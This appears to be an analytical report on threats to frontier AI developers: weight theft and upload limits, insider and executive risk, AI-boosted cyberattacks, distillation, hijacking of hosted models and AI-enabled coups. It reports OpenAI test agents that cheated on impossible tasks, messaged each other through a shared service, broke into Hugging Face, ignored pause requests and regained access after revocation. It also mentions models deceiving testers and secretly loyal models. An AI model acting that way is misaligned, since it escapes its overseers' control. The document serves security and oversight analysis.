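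If the allegations are true, an insider got a microphone that sells for 14 dollars into a room where OpenAI executives discuss the company's technology. OpenAI called the device sophisticated, citing its encryption and ability to avoid detection, but an amateur could have afforded it. A microphone can capture know-how but can't copy terabytes of weights, which is why Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat eavesdropping as a much more serious threat to research secrets than to weights. The case also suggests that routine defences can work, since the company found the device within days.

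ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google* reports that American prosecutors charged a Google engineer in March 2024. They alleged that he uploaded more than 500 confidential files over about a year while secretly working for two Chinese start-ups. The files included information about the data centres Google used to train its models.

Executives are a harder problem because the people who enforce the rules work for them. Banerjee and Aarne point out that senior leaders can often override security controls, justify unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. They worry most about a sudden jump in capability, when a chief executive might be tempted or pressured to give a very powerful model a secret loyalty. RAND's tiers fit this attacker poorly because a chief executive who can order staff to waive a control needs hardly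 any budget and has authority that no outside hacker has.

Banerjee and Aarne cite Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests as precedents for powerful people escaping accountability. These scandals are good evidence that executives will deceive the public and regulators. They are weaker evidence that an executive could corrupt a model without help, since the people with hands-on access to training are mostly researchers and engineers. An executive would probably need some of them to cooperate, and any of them might reveal the plan. That protection would weaken if AI agents took over the work. Junior staff, by contrast, can reach the training data and weights directly and attract less attention than an executive would.

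### How weak attempts add up

Even an attacker with poor odds can succeed by trying often enough, or one of many such attackers can. If each attempt has a probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each of 20 independent attempts has a 5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent. At OC2's maximum budget, all 20 would cost 200,000 dollars, a fiftieth of what one OC4 operation may cost. RAND notes that its own scores cover a single operation and therefore understate the danger from a group that makes many attempts.

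The result depends heavily on p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If p is 1 per cent, the chance that at least one of twenty attempts succeeds is about 18 per cent. If the attack needs something that weak attackers don't have, p is zero and more attempts won't help.

Shared defences also reduce the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. Suppose the company is equally likely to have no weakness or to have one that lets each attempt succeed 10 per cent of the time. The average is still 5 per cent per attempt, but the chance that at least one of twenty succeeds falls to about 44 per cent. In the extreme case, where every attempt relies on the same flaw and that flaw has a 5 per cent chance of existing, twenty attempts are no more likely to succeed than one.

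A failed attempt can also alert the company, which may then close the gap before the next one. But it can teach the attacker how the defences work, making later attempts more likely to succeed. Attempts are most likely to be independent when different attackers use different methods against different companies. The 64 per cent figure is then the chance that at least one company loses something, which matters more to the public than to any one developer.

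One success may be enough for a thief, because the developer can't take back a stolen copy of the weights. A saboteur has more reason to avoid repeated attempts, because a developer that catches one may check all its recent work, including an earlier alteration it had missed.

### How AI strengthens weaker attackers

RAND defines its tiers of attacker by skilled people, time and money, and AI can reduce the need for all three. A capable model could let one person attempt what previously took a team, or let a team run many more operations. Banerjee and Aarne expect many moderately skilled attackers to become a greater danger collectively, even if each is less sophisticated than a state.

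AISI uses a 32-step simulated attack, from initial reconnaissance to full control of the network, to measure how much of a cyberattack AI models can complete. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete every step, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The minor news site tokenfeed reports in *an ai just passed every cyberattack test britain could design* that a newer version of Mythos Preview later succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts.

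The simulated network was an easy target. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* quotes AISI's warning that the network had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that the model was not penalised for actions that would set off security alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

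AISI then built harder tests, and in December it published results for Zero Energy, a simulated company doing sensitive commercial research. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the simulated company has stronger security than the 32-step network and no deliberately planted way in. The models had to gain administrative control of its research systems. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

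Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both are within OC1's limits of several days and $1,000. But AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, which an amateur with an ordinary account could not do.

Unlike the earlier network, Zero Energy ran automated protection on its machines, but it had no security team, human or AI, to notice the attack and respond. In a real company, such a team might cut off an intruder partway through a 15-hour operation. The network was also small, had no real users and had some security features turned off. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team.

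Theft and subversion also depend on stealth, which neither simulation tested. The results are therefore stronger evidence that AI can help attackers get through a network than that it can help them stay there undetected.

The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI considers its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". Better tools, larger budgets or a human guiding the model could improve the results. This is a reasonable view of what the models can do in a simulation, but it doesn't establish whether they would succeed against people trying to stop them. AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

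Attackers are already using AI. *America's Endangered AI* (2026) describes a 2025 operation in which Chinese hackers used Anthropic's models against around 30 companies, agencies and institutions. Anthropic called it the first documented large-scale cyberattack without substantial human intervention. In the same year, OpenAI reported that Iranian hackers had tried to use language models for phishing and malware. AI therefore also helps attackers who were already capable, and a state that needs fewer people for each operation can run more operations.

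Across RAND's nine categories, AI helps attackers most with conventional hacking. It can also write a convincing message to deceive an employee. An amateur with an excellent model might hack as well as a professional team but still lack most of what makes an intelligence service dangerous, such as the money for a large bribe, the power to tap a telephone network or a team that can enter a building.

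Insiders may gain more, because they already have much of the access an outsider lacks. In the Zero Energy test, a setup error let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in. They had no login credentials, but their starting point was still closer to an insider's than to an ordinary outsider's.

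## Stealing the model

An attacker who reaches the computers that hold a model's weights still has to get a copy out, and the file is very large. A model with a trillion parameters (the individual learned numbers), each stored in one byte, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Over a connection of 100 megabits per second, the transfer takes

8 × 10^12 bits ÷ 10^8 bits per second = 80,000 seconds

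or about 22 hours. If the company lets only one gigabyte a day leave its data centre, the same transfer takes 1,000 days, and the model will be out of date long before it finishes.

Some models are larger. A reader's comment on *Text compression can help secure model weights*, an online essay about limiting outgoing data, cites Elon Musk's figure of 3 trillion parameters for his company xAI's models Grok 3 and Grok 4. At one byte per parameter, copying out the weights of one such model would take about 67 hours at the higher speed, or 3,000 days under the limit.

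Such a limit would work whatever method the attacker used because, as *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out, nobody can steal more data than leaves the building. But the company has to send answers to its customers, and the essay roughly estimates that OpenAI produces a terabyte of text a day. A limit loose enough for that traffic could, in the worst case, let a one-terabyte model out in a day. Thieves could also need fewer than the 1,000 days if they first made the weights much smaller, which *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) showed is possible. A network limit also doesn't stop an employee from carrying a storage drive out of the door.

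A longer transfer gives the company more time to notice the theft and cut the connection. Discovering the theft after the copy is complete doesn't undo it.

### What the weights give a thief

RAND calls unrestricted, unmonitored abuse of a stolen model "eminently feasible". Some of a model's safeguards, such as a trained tendency to refuse certain requests, are part of its weights. Others are separate programs that the developer runs around the model. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections*, which accompanied the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, describes programs that read prompts and answers in real time and block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Slower checks run afterwards to catch what these programs miss. A stolen copy has none of these outer protections, and the thief can train away the refusals, as people already do with open-weight models.

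The owner also loses the power to correct mistakes. If a company finds that customers are misusing its model, it can close their accounts, tighten the filters or withdraw the model, but none of this affects a copy on someone else's computers. That is why Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, considers intruders who secretly run a model inside the owner's data centre much less dangerous than ones who steal the weights, though still able to cause huge problems.

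The thief can also study the copy at leisure. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can reveal some of the techniques used to make them. A thief might also use the copy to look for weaknesses in the version the owner still sells.

But the file is only part of a working AI service. The thief doesn't get the owner's chips, the engineers who know how to run a very large model efficiently, or the software that lets the model use tools and work on long tasks. The thief also doesn't get later versions, so the stolen model falls behind as the owner improves its own, and open-weight models catch up with it within months.

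### How many copies a thief can run

Computing power limits how much work a thief can get from the stolen weights. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a frontier model costs less than 0.005 dollars per 1,000 tokens. Suppose that one copy, meaning one instance of the model working on one task, writes 50 tokens a second without a break. It writes 4.32 million tokens a day, which at RAND's upper figure costs 21.60 dollars, or about 7,900 dollars a year. The number of copies a thief can run for a year is then

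copies = yearly computing budget ÷ 7,900 dollars

The budgets below are the maximums for RAND's five tiers of attacker, on the generous assumption that attackers spend the whole amount on running the model.

| Tier | Budget | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | $1,000 | One, for about six weeks |
| OC2 | $10,000 | One, for about 15 months |
| OC3 | $1 million | About 130 for a year |
| OC4 | $10 million | About 1,300 for a year |
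| OC5 | $1 billion | About 130,000 for a year |

These numbers could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Chips have improved since 2024, but models have grown, and an agent may read far more text than it writes. RAND's budgets also cover the theft itself, and a government would probably pay for data centres separately.

Running a stolen model also requires a minimum outlay on chips. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a one-terabyte model needs at least 13 of them to run at full speed. An amateur would have to rent them, although the same chips could then run many copies of the model at once.

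Matching the 30,000 or so agents on Anthropic's main internal platform for a year would cost about 240 million dollars on these assumptions, and an OC4 budget would pay for around 4 per cent of them. A thief would therefore need a large computing programme already in place to compete in AI research, but very little computing to break into a hospital network.

### Attacks with the stolen model

The most direct route from theft to catastrophe is that the thief uses the model for cyberattacks or to develop a biological weapon.

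A thief with a modest budget could afford many cyberattacks using a stolen model. If each attempt cost $168, as a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run did in AISI's Zero Energy test, a million dollars would pay for nearly 6,000 attempts. Security teams would probably stop many of them, but the thief could choose among thousands of organisations and would need only some to be careless. To cause a catastrophe, the thief would have to disable things that people depend on, such as power or hospitals, in many places and faster than engineers could restore them.

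The company that owns the model can also use it to repair weaknesses, but this defence works much better if the company knows about the theft. A thief who stays hidden can choose when to attack, and defenders might not realise that anyone outside the company has such a tool.

For biological weapons, the loss of the outer protections matters most. Anthropic designed its filters to stop long, step-by-step help with such weapons. A thief could run the model without them and get whatever help it is capable of giving. It is uncertain how much help that would be. When Anthropic introduced these protections, it said it had not yet determined whether Claude Opus 4 was capable enough to need them. Besides the model, an attacker would need materials, equipment and someone who can do the laboratory work.

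This route requires a thief who can steal a closely guarded file and is willing to cause mass casualties, and few groups meet both conditions. Even well-funded terrorists rank only at OC3, and the strongest states have less reason to release a disease that could reach their own people or to start attacks that could lead to war. A state already at war might be more willing to attack an enemy's power grid. Otherwise, the people most likely to use a stolen model for mass killing would probably have to get it from someone else.

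### Onward spread

Someone who steals a model may sell it, give it to an ally or lose it to another thief. The risk of another theft grows with the number of holders. If five organisations each have a copy, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of having it stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41 per cent.

How far a stolen model spreads depends largely on who steals it first. Braun, who argued that sabotage alone could cause a catastrophe, points out that the governments with the best hacking agencies don't want terrorists to get AGI either. They might prefer to guard a stolen model and share it with allies at most. A state that passed the model around would also lose the advantage it gained by stealing it. Braun concludes that a company should try to stop weaker thieves even if it can't stop the strongest, because the model is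 less likely to spread widely if its thieves are fewer and more cautious.

Criminals have more reason to spread a stolen model. A gang can sell the same file many times, although each sale lowers what the next buyer will pay. An insider who believes that everyone should have the technology could publish the model. So a criminal group or an insider of this kind is most likely to be the first to spread it.

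A state's restraint might not last, either. To get much use out of a stolen model, a government would probably have to give it to companies or research institutes with enough chips to run it, and their security may be worse than the original owner's. A less cautious thief could then steal it from any of them.

### A closer race

Even if nobody uses a stolen model in an attack, the theft can cause harm by leaving developers less time for safety work. Suppose a company is eight months ahead of its nearest foreign rival and plans to spend five of them on extra safety work before it trains its next model. It would still be three months ahead when the work was done. If the rival steals the current model and closes the gap to two months, the same work would leave the company three months behind. Its managers, or its government, might decide to skip most of the work. The rival, which now has a real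 chance of winning, may cut its own safety work for the same reason.

Only a state or a state-backed company can take this route, because the thief has to use the stolen model to speed up its research. The harm is also indirect, since it occurs only if a system that one side trains in a hurry later goes badly wrong.

*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, includes a theft of this kind. In the story, Chinese spies steal Agent-2 in February 2027. Agent-2 is a model that an invented American company, OpenBrain, uses to speed up its research. An AI monitor detects the unusual transfer, but the theft succeeds. The American president orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, the invented Chinese company that receives the model, and both countries move forces towards Taiwan. DeepCent has fewer chips and never overtakes OpenBrain. Months later, OpenBrain finds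 signs that one of its newer models is working against it. In one of the two endings, officials keep using that model because they fear falling behind, and AI systems later wipe out humanity.

This scenario is fiction, so it is not evidence that events would go that way, but it does illustrate the mechanism clearly. The Americans take the fatal risk because they fear a rival that is still behind them.

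The argument holds only if the leading company would have used its lead for safety. If it was already releasing models as fast as it could, theft would reduce caution less than the eight-month example suggests. A narrower gap could even make both governments more willing to agree on limits, since neither could expect to win easily. But a government that has just discovered a theft is unlikely to trust the thief's promises, and an agreement would require it to rely on them.

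### Careless operation

In the remaining route, the model itself does the damage. A developer who knows that a model sometimes deceives its testers or exceeds its permissions may limit what it can access and have other programs monitor it. A thief gets the model without these controls, and perhaps without the test results that explain them. If the thief retrains the model to remove its refusals, its other behaviour could also change in ways nobody has checked.

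Suppose, for illustration, that a careful owner has a 1 per cent chance each year of losing control of a model, and a careless thief has a 10 per cent chance. If the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them loses control is 1 − (0.99 × 0.9), or about 11 per cent, nearly all of it from the thief. A thief as careful as the owner would roughly double the risk, to 2 per cent. In practice the risks would be linked, because both are running the same model. If the model is safe even when run carelessly, the theft adds almost nothing to the risk of losing control.

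The most likely thief is a company or state laboratory that wants the model to do important work quickly and gives it wide access to its systems. But such a thief also has reasons to be cautious, because the owner may have left a trap in the weights and no government wants to lose control of its own computers. A small gang has less to protect and is less able to test the model, but it can afford to run fewer copies, and those copies could reach fewer valuable systems. These limits matter less if the model can escape and find more computing power by itself.

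### Stealing the ideas instead

A rival that already has chips and researchers may gain more from the methods behind a model than from the model itself. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that stolen weights let a thief use one model at once, while a stolen research insight helps the thief build better models for years. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who had obtained this technique before its inventors published it could have improved every large language model they trained from then on.

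The computing power that stolen methods save is a rough measure of their value. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Two years of such progress is three halvings, so a laboratory with the new methods would need one-eighth of the computing power of one without them. This makes stolen insights especially attractive to a country that has trouble buying chips. But the average covers many ideas, most of which researchers published openly, and a single secret may save far less. How long an insight stays valuable also varies from weeks to years, depending on how soon rivals discover it for themselves.

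Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways of stealing insights, in the same nine categories that RAND used for stealing weights. Six are new, including overlooking someone's screen, drawing secrets out of staff in conversation and approaching former employees. Most of these work because a good idea can be very small. The attention mechanism, which underlies nearly all current language models, is simple enough that it could have leaked through an overheard telephone call, which a limit on outgoing data would not have stopped.

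A thief who steals a training recipe still has to supply everything else needed to build the model. The recipe is of little use to a terrorist group that has no data centre, although the group could sell it to someone who has one. Stolen insights therefore mainly make the race between states closer. The exception is methods that improve a model after its main training. These often cost little to apply, so a small team could use them to make a free open-weight model more capable, including in areas where its publishers thought it too weak to be dangerous.

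### Distillation

An attacker can also copy some of a model's abilities without breaking in, by training another model on its outputs. This technique, called distillation, is standard. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told the United States Senate that Google makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models by distilling its larger ones, and that academics often distil commercial models for research. The dispute is about competitors who distil a model secretly, on a large scale and against the owner's terms.

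In February 2026 Anthropic made such an accusation against three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Anthropic said they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, Fox News reports. The same month, OpenAI sent a memo with similar complaints to a committee of the House of Representatives, according to Mahmood's testimony there. In April the White House accused mostly China-based groups of "industrial-scale" copying, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander", PC Gamer reported.

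In September, the American agencies for signals intelligence, civilian cybersecurity and federal policing published the most detailed official account, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies that Anthropic had named, and said the six had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly bought access through resellers who hid where the requests came from. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that by mid-2026 Z.AI had used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to teach its own models step-by-step reasoning.

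Some of the details are wrong. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. The list includes GPT-5, but OpenAI released it in August 2025, and the agencies themselves date R1 to early 2025. They may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but then the period would still be wrong. Their list for Moonshot AI includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away. These errors don't refute the main accusation, which matches what the American companies reported, but they are a reason not to rely on the specifics.

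The agencies also call distillation the core of these companies' strategy, but this is harder to establish than the copying itself. Developers pre-train models on trillions of tokens, so the companies must have used other data for most of their pre-training if they copied only billions. The copied answers could still be very valuable in post-training, where a small set of good examples can have a large effect. The agencies object that DeepSeek's well-known figure of 5.6 million dollars for training V3 leaves out the cost of data it got by distillation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that the figure also excludes research and experiments before the final training run, as DeepSeek disclosed. Analysts they cite put the company's total spending on hardware well above 500 million dollars.

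A copy made this way is usually weaker than the original. According to the agencies, Moonshot AI took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, yet Kimi K3 trailed well behind the leading American models. Distillation also works only on models that outsiders can use, and the owner can block suspicious accounts or give them worse answers. Better methods could narrow the gap between copy and original. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports that researchers at Xint found a flaw in one of OpenAI's processes that might have made distillation cheaper.

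The risk of catastrophe may depend more on what happens to the copies afterwards than on how good they are. Just Security describes the American government's main concern as the flow of extracted abilities into Chinese military and intelligence systems. Anthropic argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Several of the accused companies also publish their models' weights, so abilities copied from a closed model can spread to anyone with enough chips, without a theft of weights. A state's reasons for keeping a stolen model secret don't apply to a company that gives its models away to win users.

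### The record of weight theft

Few thefts of weights have come to light, Reuters noted in a report on letters that US Representative Ro Khanna sent on 30 September 2026. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to researchers who applied for them, and someone soon posted them online. In early 2024 a model by the French company Mistral appeared online, and the company's chief executive said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it.

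In both cases the weights were leaked by people who had received them legitimately, so nobody had to breach a frontier company's defences or copy terabytes of data out undetected. The cases confirm that an owner can't recall a model after a leak. They are poor evidence about whether a leak could lead to catastrophe, because both models were far weaker than those of 2026 and both companies soon published strong models voluntarily.

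The lack of any publicly known theft by a state is only weak evidence that none has happened, because the best operations rarely become public. Suppose someone puts the chance that a state has stolen a leading company's weights at 50 per cent, and the chance that such a theft would be public by now at 20 per cent. Having heard of none, they should lower the first figure only to 0.4 ÷ 0.9, or about 44 per cent.

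The six companies behind the distillation campaigns probably didn't have the weights of the models they were copying. A company that already had Claude's weights would have little need to open thousands of fake accounts to collect Claude's answers. The campaigns are weaker evidence about whether China's intelligence services have stolen a model, since on Braun's reasoning they might keep it from the country's own companies.

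## Using the system without stealing it

An attacker can use a model without stealing a copy of it. A hosted model runs on its owner's computers and answers requests with valid credentials, so an outsider can use it with a stolen password or access key (a string of characters that lets a program use a paid model). An intruder inside the company's network can send requests through its internal tools, where the model may have fewer safeguards than the version customers see. With an administrator's rights, the intruder could also start extra copies and switch off the programs that check prompts and answers. An insider can do some of this without breaking in. Indirect prompt injection, which hides instructions in material an AI agent reads, needs no credentials, but it works only within the permissions the agent already has.

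Limits on outgoing data barely hinder an attacker who uses a model without stealing it, because only text has to leave. A copy that writes 50 tokens a second continuously produces about 17 megabytes a day, at roughly four bytes per token. A cap of one gigabyte a day would stretch the theft of a one-terabyte model to 1,000 days, but it would let out the full output of more than 50 copies.

### Borrowed computing power

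Someone who hijacks an AI system can use the owner's chips instead of having to find their own, as a thief would. A thief with 1 million dollars could run about 130 copies for a year at the running costs assumed earlier for stolen models. The roughly 30,000 agents that Anthropic reported running on its main internal platform in September 2026 would do the same amount of work in about 38 hours.

A hijacker also benefits from the owner's engineering, tools and upgrades, none of which come with stolen weights. But they leave records on someone else's computers, and they lose the model as soon as the owner shuts them out. Nor could an intruder take over the whole platform without stopping everyone else's work, which somebody would notice. The amount of work they get is

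agent-days = agents on the platform × share diverted × days until cut-off

Suppose an intruder's chance of being discovered each day equals the share of the platform they divert. An intruder who takes 1 per cent, or 300 agents, lasts 100 days on average and gets 30,000 agent-days of work. One who takes 10 per cent, or 3,000 agents, lasts 10 days on average and gets the same total sooner.

Real monitoring is probably less sensitive to small amounts of use. In IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?*, Crystal Morin of the security company Sysdig says that modest use of a hijacked model can go unnoticed, while 2 billion tokens a day may show up as a spike. If so, an intruder who keeps use low over a long period gets much more in total than one who takes a lot at once. Two billion tokens is roughly what 460 copies would write in a day, which would stand out at an ordinary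 company but would be only about 1.5 per cent of activity on a platform like Anthropic's.

### The Mythos Preview case

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but kept it from the public because of its hacking ability. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, the company offered it to Apple, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, other large companies and about 40 further organisations so that they could test and secure their own systems.

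A small group from a private online forum gained access to Claude Mythos the same day. One member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group used that person's credentials, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's report. The group found the model using details from a data breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting and training company. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* explains that these details included the naming formats of earlier Anthropic models, which let the group guess where the new one was.

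When Bloomberg broke the story on 21 April, the group had been using Mythos for roughly two weeks. It still had access then, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Anthropic had revoked the access by 28 April, the date of *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (CAL-CSIC, 2026), a bulletin from California's state cybersecurity centre. If the press reports are right about when the access began, it lasted between two and three weeks.

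Bloomberg's source said the group had used the model regularly but not for hacking, and supplied screenshots and a live demonstration. The members reportedly kept to simple tasks, such as building websites, so that Anthropic wouldn't notice them. The source also claimed they could use other unreleased Anthropic models, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's later assurance that it had no other concerns about access.

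Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment. It said it had no indication of any activity beyond the vendor or any effect on its own systems.

The case is strong evidence that outside partners are a weak point, since a contractor's login and a good guess were enough to get past the restriction on its first day. David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, which made a leak nearly inevitable. If 3,000 people each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.999^3000, or about 95 per cent. Lindner also concluded that China must already have gained access to the model. Easy access makes this more plausible, but he offered no direct evidence.

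The case is weak evidence of how well Anthropic protects its weights and training systems. The group needed only to reach one vendor's environment, which it could have done even if Anthropic's central security were excellent. Anthropic found that its own systems were unaffected, but the group is not known to have attacked them, so the finding doesn't show that they are secure.

### Hijacking exposed models

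Some attackers use AI models that don't require a login. On 21 October 2026 the security company Symantec described an attack tool that searches the internet for unprotected AI models and uses them to run its campaigns. Symantec caught it with a honeypot, a decoy that imitates an open AI server. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*, the attackers sent the decoy their full instructions during the summer. They wanted the model to find new targets, steal credentials, install cryptocurrency-mining software and reinfect compromised machines, for up to 100,000 steps without human approval.

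When attackers hijack a model, its owner pays for the computing. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* points out that the attackers also stay anonymous and avoid the account bans a provider would impose.

The decoy received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most were scans for open models, attempts to use stolen keys or searches for exposed settings files, so the count measures how intensively people look for such models and is a poor guide to how many campaigns they run. The decoy did not carry out the attackers' instructions. Symantec did not say how many attackers or compromised victims there were, according to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*.

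Such tools have many potential targets. Earlier in 2026, the security firms SentinelLabs and Censys found 175,000 publicly reachable servers running Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own machines. The servers were in 130 countries, and about half could take actions as well as write text, according to Infobae's *Ciberdelincuentes crearon un agente de IA que secuestra servidores para atacar* (2026). Another firm, Zenity Labs, recorded three operators taking over exposed servers between March and May. One operator directed automated attack software at a working French auction site.

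Half of 175,000 servers is nearly three times the number of agents on Anthropic's platform. But many of these servers probably run small open-weight models that an attacker could download for free, so the attacker would mainly gain computing power and cover. An exposed gateway to a company's paid account is more valuable because it can give access to a leading closed model. Infobae also describes an underground market that resold stolen access to more than 30 AI providers. The provider's safeguards still apply to stolen access. The attackers Symantec caught had included a jailbreak, wording meant to get a model to ignore its safety training, but their target was a decoy, so we don't know whether the jailbreak would have worked.

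### What many agents can do together

The best evidence of what someone could do with hundreds of capable agents comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test of hacking ability. No hostile outsider was involved, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes such behaviour as dangerous actions "that no human directed".

In the test, each agent had to exploit a flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code as proof. Some tasks turned out to be impossible, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but the agents found they could leave messages for one another in a shared service that supplied their software packages.

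METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. They divided the work among themselves, with some looking for flaws and others searching for credentials or coordinating. METR found that they reached milestones no agent could have reached alone, partly because some ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk. One agent became an organiser and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active.

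On 10 July an agent shared Hugging Face credentials it had found exposed on the internet. Two days later, the agents had administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's servers. They ran their own code on 41 production servers in all, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). From 13 July they turned back to OpenAI's network and eventually gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters.

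An intruder with the same access could have started or altered other work on that cluster. The agents also took direction from one another without much suspicion. In one example from OpenAI, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. A hostile outsider who could post on the same message board might therefore have directed many agents without controlling any of their accounts, although nobody has demonstrated this.

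The incident also shows some difficulties in directing so many agents. They got in each other's way, ignored requests to pause and broke into Hugging Face without improving their test scores. The model mainly responsible was unusually persistent and was running with reduced safeguards. Hundreds of agents carried out a complex intrusion into one company within days, which is far short of a catastrophe.

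### When the user is in charge

An insider with enough authority does not need to hijack an AI system to misuse it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, warns that a few company executives or government officials could gain exclusive use of the strongest systems and use them to seize power. It describes two ways that access could become this concentrated. First, rising costs, faster progress or a government takeover could leave very few frontier projects. Second, executives within a project might restrict dangerous capabilities for everyone else but demand unmonitored use for themselves, on grounds such as productivity or legal liability. Heads of state could make the same demand in the name of national security. Once AI systems replace researchers, fewer people would need access.

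Leaders with such access could use it to design weapons, hack military systems or plan a conventional coup. They could also make a model secretly loyal to them, so that it kept working for them after others gained access. The danger depends on a large gap between the leaders' systems and everyone else's, because rivals with similar systems could keep each other in check.

Forethought acknowledges that this would require AI far more capable than any that existed in April 2025, and better than top human experts at the skills needed to take power. A lead of a few months would probably be enough only if AI research sped up as sharply as Forethought expects, which is well beyond the doubled pace that METR estimated at Anthropic.

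Restricting access to a dangerous model can make this problem worse. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations to prevent misuse, but enough people still had access that a vendor's account leaked. A narrower release would have lowered the risk of a leak but given an exclusive advantage to even fewer people. Forethought proposes sharing capabilities with several independent bodies, which would need much better security than the Mythos vendor had.

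Authorised access becomes illegitimate when someone uses it for a purpose they have no authority to pursue. An engineer who uses a company's model to write malware is a clear case. Chief executives are a less clear case, because they decide much of what the company allows. They may use a model to prepare a takeover bid and keep the plan from their staff, because that is part of their job. But they have no right to use it to spy on the board or deceive a regulator, even if their login allows it.

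Forethought proposes that AI systems should follow the law and refuse to help anyone get around security, and that government AI should not serve partisan interests. Such rules would be hardest to apply in a constitutional crisis, when authorities disagree about what is legal. A rule that nobody may switch off the monitoring of their own use would be easier to enforce, because it doesn't require anyone to judge the purpose of that use in advance.

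*Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic already offers corporate customers a system that combines automated monitoring for misuse with a commitment to retain none of their data. If this protects customers' secrets well enough, executives who worry that monitoring would expose their own legitimate secrets could accept something similar.

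### Whether the owner can stop it in time

An owner who discovers a hijack can end it, which is impossible after a theft. Anthropic, for example, cut off the Mythos group. Legitimate users can lose hosted access too. Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that when an American export order shut down some versions of Mythos in June 2026, the European Union's cybersecurity agency lost access while some early testers kept theirs.

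Even after being cut off, an attacker keeps the software flaws they have found, the passwords they have stolen and any access they have gained to other networks. They may also return. After its agents caused an outage in early July, OpenAI rebuilt the affected service and revoked the agents' credentials, but by 8 July the agents were back online through another weakness. Revoking access also doesn't work against an executive whom nobody in the company has the power to cut off.

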